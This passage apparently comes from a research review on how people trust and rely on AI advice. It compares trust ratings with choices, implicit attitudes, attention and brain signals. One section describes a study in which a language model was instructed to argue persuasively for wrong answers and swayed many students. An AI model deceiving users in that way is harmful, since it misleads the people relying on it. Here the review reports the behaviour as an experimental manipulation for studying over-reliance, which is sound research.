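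This result does not show that people lack useful intuitions about errors, because participants in both groups may have been using their intuition already, and a single instruction at the start of a long session is easy to forget. In 2024, Bo and co-workers found that a disclaimer that stayed visible throughout the interaction reduced over-reliance on a language model. Intuition can also be wrong. Peters and Scharlau cite research in which people systematically mistook AI-generated faces for real ones, so a participant who followed their intuition about such a face might have rejected correct advice.

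### Advisors that were always wrong

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave some participants an advisor that was wrong every time, unlike an AI that gets worse for a while but is still right most of the time.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor by text message and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the advisor was a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as possible for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. During the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always argued for the right answer, an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer, and a "mixed" one did each half of the time. In the fifth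 conversation, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and Jones and colleagues counted how often participants adopted its answer. Participants rated the advisor at the end.

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second received no feedback. In both experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the participant had been very unsure about. The table shows how many people adopted the advisor's answer in that conversation and how they rated it from 1 to 7.

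| | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback: adopted its last answer | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| With feedback: how reliable it was | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |
| With feedback: how often it was incorrect | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| No feedback: adopted its last answer | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| No feedback: how reliable it was | 4.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| No feedback: how often it was incorrect | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

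Students with feedback relied less on the unhelpful advisor and rated it much worse, but 61% still adopted its last answer after seeing it get four questions out of four wrong. Without feedback, the advisor's record made no difference to how many students it persuaded. The ratings from students without feedback were slightly more informative than their choices. They thought that the helpful advisor had been incorrect less often than the other two, but the differences in rated reliability could be due to chance.

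So many students in the second experiment adopted the advisor's answer that a helpful advisor had little room to do better. A third experiment, with 420 students, avoided this problem. This time, the last conversation was about the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the advisor always argued for the wrong answer. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not.

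With feedback, 67% of students adopted the wrong answer from an advisor that had been right four times, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the figures were 38% for the advisor that had been right and 48% for the one that had been wrong. This 10-point difference could easily be due to chance, since its margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

Feedback therefore helped students match their reliance to the advisor's record, but this did not protect them from a new error. Students with the helpful advisor had good reason to trust it, and as a result two thirds of them gave up a correct answer in the one case where the advisor was wrong.

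Without feedback, students' ratings again differed between the helpful and unhelpful advisors, but not on the same measures as before. This time, students gave similar estimates of how often the two advisors had been incorrect, but rated the unhelpful one as less persuasive and more deceptive. Other students did not talk to the advisor and saw only a short message claiming that a particular answer was correct. Without feedback, none of their ratings differed measurably between good and bad advice, so the students in the conversations probably noticed something in the advisor's arguments.

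Their choices during the first four conversations support this. In the second experiment, when the advisor disagreed with them, students adopted the helpful advisor's answer 83% of the time and the unhelpful advisor's 53% of the time. False arguments were evidently harder to defend when the student felt sure of the right answer. In the third experiment, this gap was small in the first conversation and grew over the next three, which would fit students learning to doubt the unhelpful advisor. But they were no less likely to adopt its answer in the last conversation.

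Students could have rated the advisor from memory of these disagreements. In the second experiment, each student disagreed with the advisor about two of the first four questions. Students with the unhelpful advisor kept their own answer in an average of 0.9 of these two disagreements, and students with the helpful advisor in 0.3. A student who remembered keeping their own answer would naturally say that the advisor had sometimes been wrong. Jones and colleagues also consider this explanation, and suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their answers but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

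The design also removed a clue that people might use outside the laboratory. Each student had answered two of the first four questions correctly and two incorrectly. The helpful advisor agreed with the two correct answers and the unhelpful one with the two incorrect answers, so students could not tell the advisors apart by how often each agreed with them. Giving more weight to agreement on questions where they felt confident would not have helped either, because Jones and colleagues had chosen questions on which the students were confident whether they were right or wrong. The questions were also deceptive, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were incorrect. People whose confident answers are more often right might detect a bad advisor without feedback.

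In a fourth experiment, all 263 decision-makers received feedback, and some of them talked to another participant instead of a language model. A language model that had been right four times persuaded 90% of people in the last conversation, compared with 55% for one that had been right only twice. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference too small to show an effect. People still estimated that the human advisors with the worse record had been wrong more often, so they again distinguished between advisors in their ratings but not measurably in their choices.

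These advisors were unusual because they deliberately misled people. Participants also earned nothing extra for correct answers. People might check an AI more carefully if they had money at stake, or might more easily catch errors that the AI was not trying to defend.

### Choices that changed while trust did not

A study of a simpler automated system found the opposite pattern. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) asked online participants whether images made of blue and orange squares, presented as soil samples, contained more blue or more orange. This was difficult because the colours were in a ratio of 51 to 49. Participants answered, saw the system's recommendation and then gave a final answer.

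The experiment had six blocks of 50 images. The system's accuracy changed by ten percentage points from block to block, rising from 50% to 100% for one group and falling from 100% to 50% for the other. After every ten images, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated detection system" and their confidence in their own ability. Holland and colleagues recruited 139 people and analysed the 80 whose first answers were accurate enough to suggest they had paid attention.

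Neither trust ratings nor self-confidence changed measurably in either group, but participants' choices followed the system's accuracy. When the system disagreed with their first answer, the group with the improving system became more likely to switch to its recommendation, and the group with the deteriorating system became less likely to. The estimated changes were about 2 and 3 percentage points per block, respectively, or about 10 and 15 points over the whole experiment. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was.

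People seem to have relied on the system more when it was better, without being able to report that it was better. This looks like tacit knowledge, but another explanation doesn't require people to know anything about the system.

Suppose a participant's first answers are right 75% of the time, and the participant never learns anything about the system. They often feel less sure when they are wrong, so when the system disagrees with them, they switch 50% of the time if their first answer was wrong and 35% of the time if it was right. If the system is no better than chance, their first answer is right in three quarters of the disagreements, so they switch in 39% of them. If the system is always right, it disagrees with them only when they are wrong, so they switch in 50% of the disagreements. Their switching rate is 11 percentage points higher with the accurate system, about the same increase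 as in the experiment, although their attitude to the system has not changed.

Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by analysing right and wrong recommendations separately. If people sense that the system is improving, they should become more willing to switch to both kinds of recommendation, but if they only react to their own uncertainty, their willingness to switch to each kind should stay the same. Holland and colleagues deliberately scored switches regardless of whether they were correct, so their published result fits both explanations.

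The trust ratings are also hard to interpret. An earlier experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues changed a system's accuracy in the same two ways, and trust fell in both groups, including the one whose system improved. The main difference in procedure was that Holland and colleagues asked for an answer before showing the recommendation. They suggest that committing to an answer first may change how people see the advice. If so, asking for an answer first, which is the usual way to measure reliance, could affect the trust ratings that researchers want to compare with reliance.

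### Cases where ratings and choices agree

Ratings and behaviour match more closely when a system's problems are obvious. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, studied 40 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself, so participants could watch videos on a tablet, but they remained responsible for safety and could take over at any time.

The first drive was in sunshine. In the second, it rained heavily, the car sometimes swerved slightly towards the lane marking, and participants believed that half of their payment depended on how well the drive went. Average trust fell from 5.7 out of 7 in the first drive to 3.8 in the second. Participants took control more often, 3.3 times on average compared with 1.3, and the share of time they spent looking at the videos fell from 42% to 27%. All participants did the safer drive first, so the order could have contributed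 to these changes, but trust usually grows as people get used to an automated car.

In a third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Drivers' trust dropped at once and then recovered gradually. They also began watching the road more, but they returned to their videos without a comparable delay. Ebinger and colleagues could not tell whether this difference in timing was real, because they asked about trust at particular moments but averaged drivers' attention over whole minutes, which could have hidden a gradual change.

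Drivers could see and feel the swerves, so they knew without being told that the system had made a mistake. Someone who reads a false but fluent explanation of a physics problem has no such signal. People may therefore adjust both their ratings and their behaviour when they are sure something has gone wrong, but less consistently when they only suspect it.

How well behaviour matches ratings also depends on which behaviour is measured. In *When AI Stays Silent*, Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2026) asked 44 participants to plan how an aircraft should avoid bad weather. The first 150 trials gathered information about their decisions, and in another 20 a support system predicted the right decision. It made a recommendation only when its prediction differed from the participant's decision.

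Participants who rejected more of the recommendations reported less trust on the twelve-statement scale by Jian, Bisantz and Drury. The correlation was −.62, so trust accounted for about 38% of the variation in how often people rejected recommendations. Trust also correlated with how often they accepted a recommendation (.47), but not with how often the system silently agreed with them (−.02).

Ramon Alaman and colleagues conclude that people base their trust on explicit feedback and give little weight to silent agreement. The correlations fit this view, but people may also have rejected recommendations because they already distrusted the system. In either case, a score that counted every decision matching the system's would combine silent agreements with accepted recommendations, and would probably correlate more weakly with trust than the rejection rate does.

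Across research on automation, how much people trust a system appears to be weakly related to how much they depend on it. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that reported correlations between the two and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low".

### Whether the gaps are evidence of tacit knowledge

The table compares the direction of the differences in these experiments.

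| Comparison | Ratings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and Scharlau: after the AI's errors, compared with before | Less trust, more distrust | Similar performance and reported use |
| Jones and colleagues: unhelpful advisor without feedback, compared with helpful | Worse on some questions | No clear difference in the last conversation |
| Holland and colleagues: improving system, compared with deteriorating | No clear difference | Switches followed the system's accuracy |
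| Ebinger and colleagues: risky drive, compared with safe | Less trust | Less reliance |

Only the experiment with coloured squares fits the pattern of tacit knowledge, and people's uncertainty about their own answers could also explain its result. In the experiments on image classification and on advice by text message, people reported doubts when asked but did not clearly act on them. They were therefore aware of their doubts, even if the doubts may have been vague and people may not have known where they came from.

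Participants in Peters and Scharlau's study could also describe their own behaviour. After the errors, they said they trusted the advice less but used it as much as before. These two reports are compatible, since people can decide an imperfect adviser is still worth using. It would be misleading to treat their choices as the real measure of their beliefs and their lower trust ratings as a mistake.

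Trust ratings are also a poor test of whether knowledge is tacit, because they may not measure the knowledge that people used. In the experiment with coloured squares, participants rated a statement about trust in general, not about how often the system had been right in the latest block. Someone who noticed that its accuracy had risen from 60% to 90% might still have given the same rating, because they considered any system that made mistakes untrustworthy.

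### General ratings and single cases

A general rating can miss what people think about individual pieces of advice. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) collected both kinds of rating from 418 people in the United Kingdom for *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI). Each participant saw 15 AI assessments of skin lesions for melanoma, a type of skin cancer. The assessments came with a reliability score and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. For each case, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. Before and after the 15 cases, they also completed a 30-statement questionnaire about their trust in the AI as a whole.

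Each participant saw one of five sets of cases, which differed in how well the AI performed. The set accounted for 6.4% of the variation in participants' trust in individual predictions, but only 0.2% of the variation in their answers to the general questionnaire. Ratings of single cases were more sensitive to what people had just seen, though they still depended mostly on other things. A researcher who compared only the general ratings with people's choices could conclude that participants had not noticed how well the AI performed.

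The experiment also varied what people learned about the AI in advance. Some received only basic information, while others saw examples of confident or unconfident predictions. One group also learned that small changes to a photograph, such as rotating or blurring it, could greatly change the prediction. Compared with basic information alone, this warning changed the ratings of individual cases, but it had no clear effect on general trust once Ventura and colleagues accounted for prior differences between participants. Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

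Even when rating single cases, people apparently did not distinguish much between trusting a prediction, finding it trustworthy and thinking it was accurate. The correlations between these three ratings ranged from .87 to .93. Ventura and colleagues did not ask participants to make any decisions, so their results show how two kinds of rating differ but not which predicts reliance better.

### Self-confidence

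People compare an AI's answer with their own, so their decision depends on their confidence in their own answer as well as their trust in the AI. Suppose a person and an AI choose different answers to a question with two options. If the person's errors are independent of the AI's, the person should switch only if they think the AI is more likely to be right than they are.

People can reasonably rate their trust in an AI much lower than before and still make the same choices about when to follow it. For example, someone might disagree with an AI about ten questions, and be 60% sure of five of their answers and 95% sure of the other five. If they believe the AI is right 90% of the time, they should switch to the AI's answer on the first five questions and keep their own on the rest. If they then see the AI make several mistakes and lower their estimate to 70%, they should still switch on the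 same five questions.

This could explain why participants in Peters and Scharlau's study trusted the advice less after the errors but seem to have used it as much as before. Choices could also change while ratings stayed the same. If someone were about 80% sure of all ten answers, a fall in their estimate of the AI's accuracy from 82% to 78% would be enough to change every choice, but it might not change their trust rating on a scale from 1 to 7.

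The results of Jones and colleagues show how much self-confidence matters. With feedback, an unhelpful advisor persuaded 61% of students when they were very unsure of their answers, but only 21% in the later experiment, when they were almost certain. The advisor's record was equally bad in both. Even unsure students had reason not to follow it, because its record, taken at face value, favoured choosing the opposite of whatever it recommended. The arguments probably persuaded some students, because language models were much more convincing in conversation than in short messages that gave only an answer.

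### Timing

A person who rates their trust in an AI may think of its last few pieces of advice or of everything it has done so far, and the two can lead to quite different ratings. In the experiments by Peters and Scharlau, participants rated their trust after the second, fourth, sixth, eighth and ninth of nine blocks. The table shows how accurate the advice would have been on average since the previous rating and since the start.

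| Rating | Accuracy since the previous rating | Accuracy since the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 83% | 86% |
| 3 | 53% | 75% |
| 4 | 90% | 79% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% |

Peters and Scharlau asked people how much they trusted the AI's advice without specifying a period. Participants who thought only of recent advice should have reported as much trust at the end as at the beginning. If they thought of the whole session, their trust should have dropped at the third rating and recovered only a little, which is close to what the study found. Participants may therefore have rated the whole session accurately while basing their choices on how good the advice currently seemed.

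Peters and Scharlau instead cite an older idea from trust research, that people lose trust more easily than they regain it. Both explanations could be true. The driving experiment gives some support to the idea that it matters which question participants are asked, because Ebinger and colleagues asked how much they trusted the system "at the moment", and trust recovered fully within the same drive. But a car that swerves twice differs from an AI that gives bad advice for 72 images, so a better test would ask both questions of people who had received the same advice.

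Timing also matters for the conversations with advisors. Students rated the advisor after making their last choice, so the ratings could reflect second thoughts about that conversation. Students who had just adopted the advisor's answer could also have rated the advisor more favourably to be consistent with their choice.

### Unreliable measures

Even if trust and reliance were closely related, a study could find a weak correlation because it measured them badly. Psychologists call a measure reliable if it gives similar results when they repeat it under the same conditions. (The reliability of an AI means something different.) Reliability ranges from 0, when the differences between people's scores are all due to chance, to 1, when they are all real.

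A standard formula gives the correlation that researchers should expect to observe:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the choice score)

If the true correlation between trust and reliance is 0.6, and the measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the observed correlation will be about

0.6 × √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.35.

The true relationship accounts for 36% of the differences between people, but the observed relationship accounts for only about 13%. With the same measures, even a perfect relationship would produce a correlation of only 0.59. Low average correlations, like those in the review by Patton and Wickens, may therefore underestimate how closely trust and reliance are related.

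Many of the measures in these experiments are probably quite unreliable. Peters and Scharlau measured trust and distrust with one question each so that they could repeat the questions during the task. They acknowledge that this may have missed important aspects of both, and that some participants may have reversed their trust rating to answer the question about distrust. Longer questionnaires are usually more reliable. In the study of skin lesions, the 30-statement general questionnaire had a reliability of .93 at the end, compared with .41 for a two-question check.

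Scores based on choices can be even less reliable. Jones and colleagues tested their main predictions on one choice per person. If a student would follow the advisor in 60% of similar conversations, that one choice will show them either following it or not, partly by chance. This makes it difficult to predict an individual student's choice from their ratings.

Unreliable measures cannot explain every gap, however. Random errors in individual scores tend to cancel out in an average over many people. They can hide a difference between two groups in a small study, but they do not create a consistent drop in average trust like the one Peters and Scharlau found. They also do not easily explain why students rated an unhelpful advisor as more deceptive, a difference that would arise by chance less than once in a thousand studies. But each student answered several questions about the advisor, so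 we should expect an occasional odd result. In the second experiment, for example, students thought the unhelpful advisor was less likely to have made accidental errors than the mixed one.

Researchers looking for tacit knowledge would need to ask people about the same piece of advice they are about to accept or reject. In each of a hundred or more cases, a participant could see the advice, estimate the chance that it is right, and then accept or reject it. Other participants would decide without giving estimates, to check whether estimating changes people's choices. If people rejected wrong advice more often than right advice when they had given both the same estimate, differences in the timing or scope of the question could not explain it. Researchers would still have to allow for estimates too coarse to capture a weak suspicion.

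## Indirect measures of doubt: associations, attention and brain signals

Ratings capture only the doubts that people feel and can place on a scale. Asking for ratings can also change behaviour, because someone who has to rate every answer may start looking for errors they would otherwise have missed. Some researchers therefore try to infer doubt from other signals, such as how fast people respond, what they pay attention to or how their brains react.

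Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, give two further reasons for this approach. Trust changes during a task, so occasional ratings miss much of the change. Researchers also cannot observe trust directly, so they have to infer it even when they use a questionnaire. Kohn and colleagues note that bodily signals may avoid the limits of introspection but have their own weaknesses.

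The main weakness of indirect measures is that a signal can have causes other than doubt. Suppose a volunteer checks the labels from the earlier wildlife example, in which the AI got 48 of 50 daytime photographs right but only 32 of 50 night ones. She spends two seconds on each daytime photograph and four on each night one, whether the label is right or wrong. She averages 3.8 seconds on the wrong labels and 2.8 on the right ones, because 18 of the 20 wrong labels belong to night photographs. The extra second reflects the difficulty of judging dark photographs, though it could be mistaken for doubt about the wrong labels.

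A signal is better evidence of intuitive doubt if it differs between right and wrong advice on equally difficult cases. Ideally, it also appears when people report no doubt, and people who show it make better decisions.

### Implicit association tests

An Implicit Association Test infers people's attitudes from how quickly they sort words and pictures. In a version about AI, people use two keys to sort pictures into AI and humans, and the same two keys to sort words into good and bad. AI shares a key with the good words in one part of the test and with the bad words in another. People sort faster when they associate the two categories that share a key, so someone who is faster when AI shares a key with bad words seems to have a more negative attitude to AI than to humans.

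*Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence* (Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues, 2022) compared the results of such a test with people's stated opinions. The researchers, from the universities of Padua and Turin, analysed answers they had collected from 829 online workers in December 2020 and January 2021. The test used five pictures of AI and five of people doing the same jobs, such as a delivery drone and a delivery boy, or a driverless car and a human driver. It also used words such as "joyful" and "nasty".

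The test produces a d-score, which is unrelated to the d′ of signal detection theory:

d-score = (average time when AI shares a key with good words − average time when AI shares a key with bad words) ÷ standard deviation of the times in both parts

Someone who averages 900 milliseconds when AI shares a key with good words and 800 when it shares one with bad words, with a standard deviation of 250, has a d-score of 0.4. Fietta and colleagues counted a score above 0.2 as a preference for humans, a score below −0.2 as a preference for AI, and anything in between as neutral.

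Participants also rated their opinion of AI from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The table compares the two measures using counts from Fietta and colleagues.

| Stated opinion of AI | Test: prefers humans | Test: neutral | Test: prefers AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (584 people) | 439 | 107 | 38 |
| Neutral (194 people) | 158 | 26 | 10 |
| Negative (51 people) | 42 | 6 | 3 |

Most people expressed a positive opinion of AI, but 77% of participants responded faster when AI shared a key with negative words. Only 106 people (13%) fell into the same category on both measures. Fietta and colleagues conclude that unconscious biases affect people's attitudes to technology.

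However, about 108 people would have been in the same category if the two measures had been unrelated. The test showed a preference for humans in 75% of people with a positive opinion of AI, 81% of those with a neutral opinion and 82% of those with a negative one. People's test results therefore varied very little with their stated opinions. This could mean that people have negative attitudes they are unaware of, or that the two measures assess different things.

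The opinion question was about AI alone, whereas the test compared AI with humans, so someone could think well of delivery drones and still prefer a delivery boy. Fietta and colleagues recommend opinion questions that match the test more closely. They also acknowledge that all their pictures of AI showed machines replacing people. Participants may therefore have been reacting to unemployment or, because one picture showed a war drone, to war. The data were collected almost two years before ChatGPT was released, so they describe attitudes to AI before most people had talked to a chatbot.

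The test did detect some real differences between people. Participants who worked in AI had more favourable scores than others and also expressed more favourable opinions.

Ryan Koch's *Implicit Vs Explicit Measures of Trust in Human Robot Interaction* (2017) also found little agreement between the two kinds of measure. Among 53 people, implicit and stated attitudes to robots had a weak negative relationship. Researchers still adapt the test to new machines. *Testing Implicit Attitudes Toward Prospective Military Reconnaissance Robots* (2025) used a version about remotely piloted robots, on the grounds that most research on whether soldiers accept robots relies only on self-report.

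In *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why*, Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues (2013) examined how implicit attitudes towards automation affect trust in a particular system. They concluded that users may be unable to report accurately why they trust a system as much as they do, so explaining their trust may require both implicit and explicit measures. They also suggested that implicit attitudes could be used to calibrate trust.

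This kind of intervention could correct trust that is too high or too low overall, but it would not help people identify which answers are wrong.

A person's score can also change from one session to the next. In the example above, a d-score of 0.2 corresponds to a difference of only 50 milliseconds between the two parts of the test, so a brief distraction could move someone from one category to another. Averaging scores over repeated tests would reduce this problem.

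The implicit test measures a general attitude rather than a reaction to a particular answer, and repeating it would not solve this more basic problem. In a 2016 conference paper, *Do You Know if You Trust a Robot?*, participants took the test before they worked with robots that behaved either reliably or unreliably. The test showed more reservations about trusting robots than about trusting humans, but it came too early to show whether participants noticed the robots' mistakes. Their answers to the questionnaires did depend on how reliable the robots were.

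### Attention to wrongly labelled shapes

Attention can change from one moment to the next, so it might reveal doubts about particular answers. In *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau tested whether people pay more attention to images that an AI has labelled wrongly.

An eye tracker can miss such changes, because people can shift their attention without moving their eyes. Peters and colleagues used a temporal-order task instead. Two shapes appear side by side on a screen. Each briefly disappears and reappears, usually one slightly before the other, and participants say which flickered first. People tend to notice a flicker sooner if they are already paying attention to the shape.

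Bundesen's Theory of Visual Attention (1990) turns these answers into two estimates. Attentional capacity, C, is how fast a person can process the flickers, so a capacity of 100 hertz means 100 flickers per second. Attentional weight, w, is the share of this capacity that one shape receives. If w is 0.6 for one shape, it is 0.4 for the other.

According to the theory, the two flickers race to enter short-term memory, and the person reports the winner as the first. If one shape flickers t seconds before the other and has weight w, the chance that the person correctly names it as the first is

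1 − (1 − w) × e^(−C × w × t)

Here e^(−C × w × t) is the chance that the person has not yet registered the first flicker when the second occurs. In that case, the second flicker has a chance of 1 − w of being registered first.

With a capacity of 100 hertz, equal weights and a gap of 20 milliseconds, a person will correctly judge which shape flickered first about 82% of the time. If capacity falls to 50 hertz, accuracy drops to 70% because the person is slower to register both flickers. If capacity stays at 100 hertz but the first shape's weight rises to 0.6, accuracy rises to 88%, though the person would do worse when the other shape flickered first. A change in capacity (C) therefore affects overall accuracy, while a change in weight (w) makes people favour one shape.

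Peters and colleagues expected people to give more weight to a wrongly labelled shape if they distrusted its label. They made no firm prediction about whether capacity would rise or fall. Errors might raise it by making people more alert, or the mismatch between shape and label might lower it by demanding extra effort.

Their first experiment tested whether the method worked with these shapes, without any AI labels. The 32 participants learned to sort blue and red line drawings into two types. The blue ones were easier because their curved line alone identified the type, whereas the red ones also required comparing width and height. In a quarter of the trials, participants had to classify both shapes after judging the flickers.

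Peters and colleagues expected the harder shapes to attract more attention, but the easier ones did. When a red shape appeared beside a blue one, the red shape received only 45% of the capacity. Peters and colleagues suggest that participants may have concentrated on the easier shape because they had only two seconds to classify each pair.

Colour is another possible explanation, because the blue lines were darker than the red ones and stood out more from the grey background. When both shapes were red but one had proportions that were harder to judge, the harder one received 51% of the capacity, so difficulty had almost no effect when the colours were the same. Peters and colleagues doubt that colour alone caused the effect, because the lines were thin and participants were busy classifying the shapes. They recommend switching the colours to test this.

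The second experiment, with 51 participants, added the labels. An "A" or "B" in the middle of the screen was the supposed AI's label for both shapes. It could be right about both, wrong about both, or right about only one (a mixed pair). Participants first judged which shape had flickered first and then said, for each shape, whether the label was correct. The table shows the estimated capacity with its 95% interval, the range that probably contains the true value, and the average weight. For mixed pairs, the weight is that of the wrongly labelled shape.

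| Labels | Capacity C | 95% interval | Weight w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 112 Hz | 106 to 118 | 0.50 |
| One right, one wrong | 107 Hz | 101 to 112 | 0.50 |
| Both wrong | 106 Hz | 100 to 111 | 0.50 |

Wrongly labelled shapes did not attract more attention than correctly labelled ones. The method again detected a difference between easier and harder shapes, so this result was not simply due to the method missing small shifts in weight. At the end, participants reported whether they had focused more on shapes whose labels they were sure about or on the others, but their reports did not match any clear pattern in the weights.

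Capacity was 6 hertz lower when both labels were wrong than when both were right, but the interval for this difference ran from −2.1 to 14, so there may have been no drop. Peters and colleagues treated differences below 5 hertz as too small to matter. The true difference was only 1.49 times as likely to be above that limit as below it, which they call anecdotal evidence. Even if the drop was real, the formula with equal weights implies that going from 112 to 106 hertz lowers the chance of a correct answer about the flickers by at most about one percentage point.

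The drop in capacity did not seem to help people judge the labels. Participants whose capacity fell more were no better at saying which labels were correct (r = 0.04), and the data were more than five times as likely if there was no relationship as if there was one. However, this comparison is between people, so it does not show whether a person judged labels better in the trials in which their attention changed. The method cannot test this directly, because each estimate of C and w combines answers from many trials.

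Even a larger drop would not have shown that people sensed errors unconsciously, because they could have noticed many of the errors consciously before the shapes began to flicker. To take part in the main experiment, they had to classify at least 80% of the shapes correctly in a practice round. They also knew they would have to check every label, and they saw the shapes for almost two seconds before the flicker began. Peters and colleagues suggest that participants may have started preparing to answer that the label was wrong, which could be more demanding than confirming a correct label. A test of unconscious doubt would need errors that people cannot identify reliably.

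Participants also knew that the AI was simulated. Peters and colleagues told them to imagine that an AI had produced the labels, because many students at the university had already taken part in experiments with fake AI advice and were unlikely to believe such advice was real again. Peters and colleagues do not expect this to have much effect on whether participants noticed errors, but it could affect distrust, because a person who knows that an experimenter invented the labels has little reason to form an opinion of the AI.

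The experiment was also meant to test whether people benefit from more time when in doubt. In a quarter of the trials, participants could ask to see a shape again later instead of judging its label at once. Only 12 participants ever did so, most of them rarely, so the results do not show whether this option helps.

Peters and colleagues conclude that neither estimate clearly indicates healthy distrust. They suggest giving people an AI that makes errors only on one kind of shape, letting them discover the pattern, and then measuring whether they pay more attention to those shapes. The errors in their experiment followed no such pattern.

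### Brain responses to an AI's answers

Brain recordings can follow a person's reaction to a single answer within fractions of a second. In electroencephalography (EEG), electrodes on the scalp pick up small changes in voltage. The signal from one trial is noisy, so researchers average many trials aligned to the same event, such as the moment an AI's answer appears. Averaging largely cancels out activity unrelated to the event.

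When people watch a machine make an obvious mistake, their brains produce signals like those that appear when they watch another person make one. De Visser and co-workers (2018) and Somon and co-workers (2019) recorded these signals in tasks with clear right answers. But participants in such tasks can usually see the error for themselves, so the signals may simply accompany conscious recognition.

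Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, used a task in which errors were not obvious. The 34 participants judged whether each of 560 faces was real or AI-generated while EEG electrodes recorded their brain activity. They pressed a key, and 0.3 seconds later a coloured robot icon showed the AI's answer. They never learned which answers were right. After each block of 28 faces, they rated the AI's reliability from 0% to 100%.

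Participants believed that the AI judged the faces independently, but a program made it agree with them on 75% of the faces and disagree on a random 25%.

About 0.3 seconds after the AI's answer appeared, the voltage at an electrode near the back of participants' heads was 1.3 microvolts lower when the AI disagreed with them than when it agreed. By 0.7 seconds, it was 3.1 microvolts higher. Roeder and colleagues interpret the early dip as a sign that participants detected a conflict, and the later rise as a sign that they shifted their attention and then updated their working memory. The dip was stronger after participants had judged a face to be fake, and the rise was stronger after they had judged it to be real.

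These signals show that people registered the AI's disagreement, but not that they recognised its errors. Participants judged about 50% of the faces correctly, no better than chance. The AI disagreed with them at random, so it was also right about half the time, whether it agreed or not. Detecting its disagreement from brain signals therefore could not reveal whether it was wrong.

When people can do a task better than chance, researchers could easily mistake the same signals for error detection. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time, an AI is right 80% of the time, and their errors on questions with two possible answers are independent. The AI will then disagree with the person on 70% of the questions it gets wrong but only 30% of those it gets right. A brain signal that responded only to disagreement would therefore occur more than twice as often after wrong AI answers as after right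 ones. Researchers could learn as much by comparing the person's answers with the AI's. To show that a signal reflects more than disagreement, they would have to find that it differs between right and wrong AI answers among those the person disagreed with.

Disagreement was also rarer than agreement, and brains respond strongly to rare events of many kinds. Roeder and colleagues acknowledge that their task resembles the classic "oddball" experiment, in which an unusual stimulus interrupts a series of common ones. An experiment in which the AI disagreed half the time would show how much of the response depended on rarity.

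Changes in the reliability ratings from one block to the next were related to brain activity while participants were still looking at the face, about 0.4 to 0.05 seconds before they pressed the key. The AI's answer about that face had not yet appeared, so the activity could not have been a reaction to it.

Roeder and colleagues suggest that participants used their confidence in their own judgements, perhaps subconsciously, when they rated the AI. This would fit Pescetelli and Yeung's proposal that people who get no feedback learn more about an adviser from agreement on questions where they feel confident. Brain activity was also most strongly related to ratings when the participant and the AI agreed that the face was real.

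The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Participants did not rate their own confidence, so the brain activity may have reflected something else. Roeder and colleagues had tentatively expected the ratings to follow the response to the AI's answer instead. At one electrode and one moment, the activity tended to rise with the ratings in 25 participants and fall in the other nine. Participants also rated the AI only once per block. Roeder and colleagues note that ratings after every face, along with ratings of self-confidence, could help clarify whether people were aware of the process.

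This confidence would also have been a poor guide to the AI's accuracy, because people whose own judgements are no better than chance cannot learn how accurate the AI is from whether it agrees with them. So the brain activity may have preceded a change in trust without making that trust more accurate.

The reviewers for the journal *eLife* called the investigation useful but considered its theoretical framework and design incomplete. They objected that participants did not really work with the AI, since its answers had no effect on their decisions. One reviewer asked whether people had tried to do the task or had pressed keys at random. There is some evidence that they tried. Most participants preferred one of the two answers and gave it faster. Roeder and colleagues, who interviewed participants afterwards, replied that all of them seemed engaged in the task. It is harder to answer the objection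 that the experiment had no condition without AI, and so cannot show whether the responses were specific to AI or would follow any uncertain feedback.

### Gaze, response times and mouse movements

Eye tracking is easier than EEG to use outside a laboratory, and in some tasks where people look is closely connected to their decisions. A driver who watches the road is more likely to see an obstacle. The drivers in Ebinger and colleagues' simulator watched their videos less when they trusted the car less.

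*From Initial to Situational Automation Trust* (Tang, Lu and You, 2026) tested whether gaze, hazard detection and reaction time measure the same thing. In a driving simulator, 30 male students aged 18 to 26 first used a fully automated car, then drove manually, and finally used a semi-automated car that they had to monitor. They completed 20 trials with each automated car. In five, the automation failed and the driver had to brake to avoid a collision. The other 15 contained no real hazard, though some included a false alarm from the car's sensors.

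Tang and colleagues found that drivers were better at telling real hazards from false ones in the semi-automated car (d′ = 0.81) than in the fully automated one (d′ = 0.28). Drivers also spent more of their viewing time on the instrument panel in the semi-automated car (32% versus 7%). They braked about equally fast in both cars after the researchers allowed for practice.

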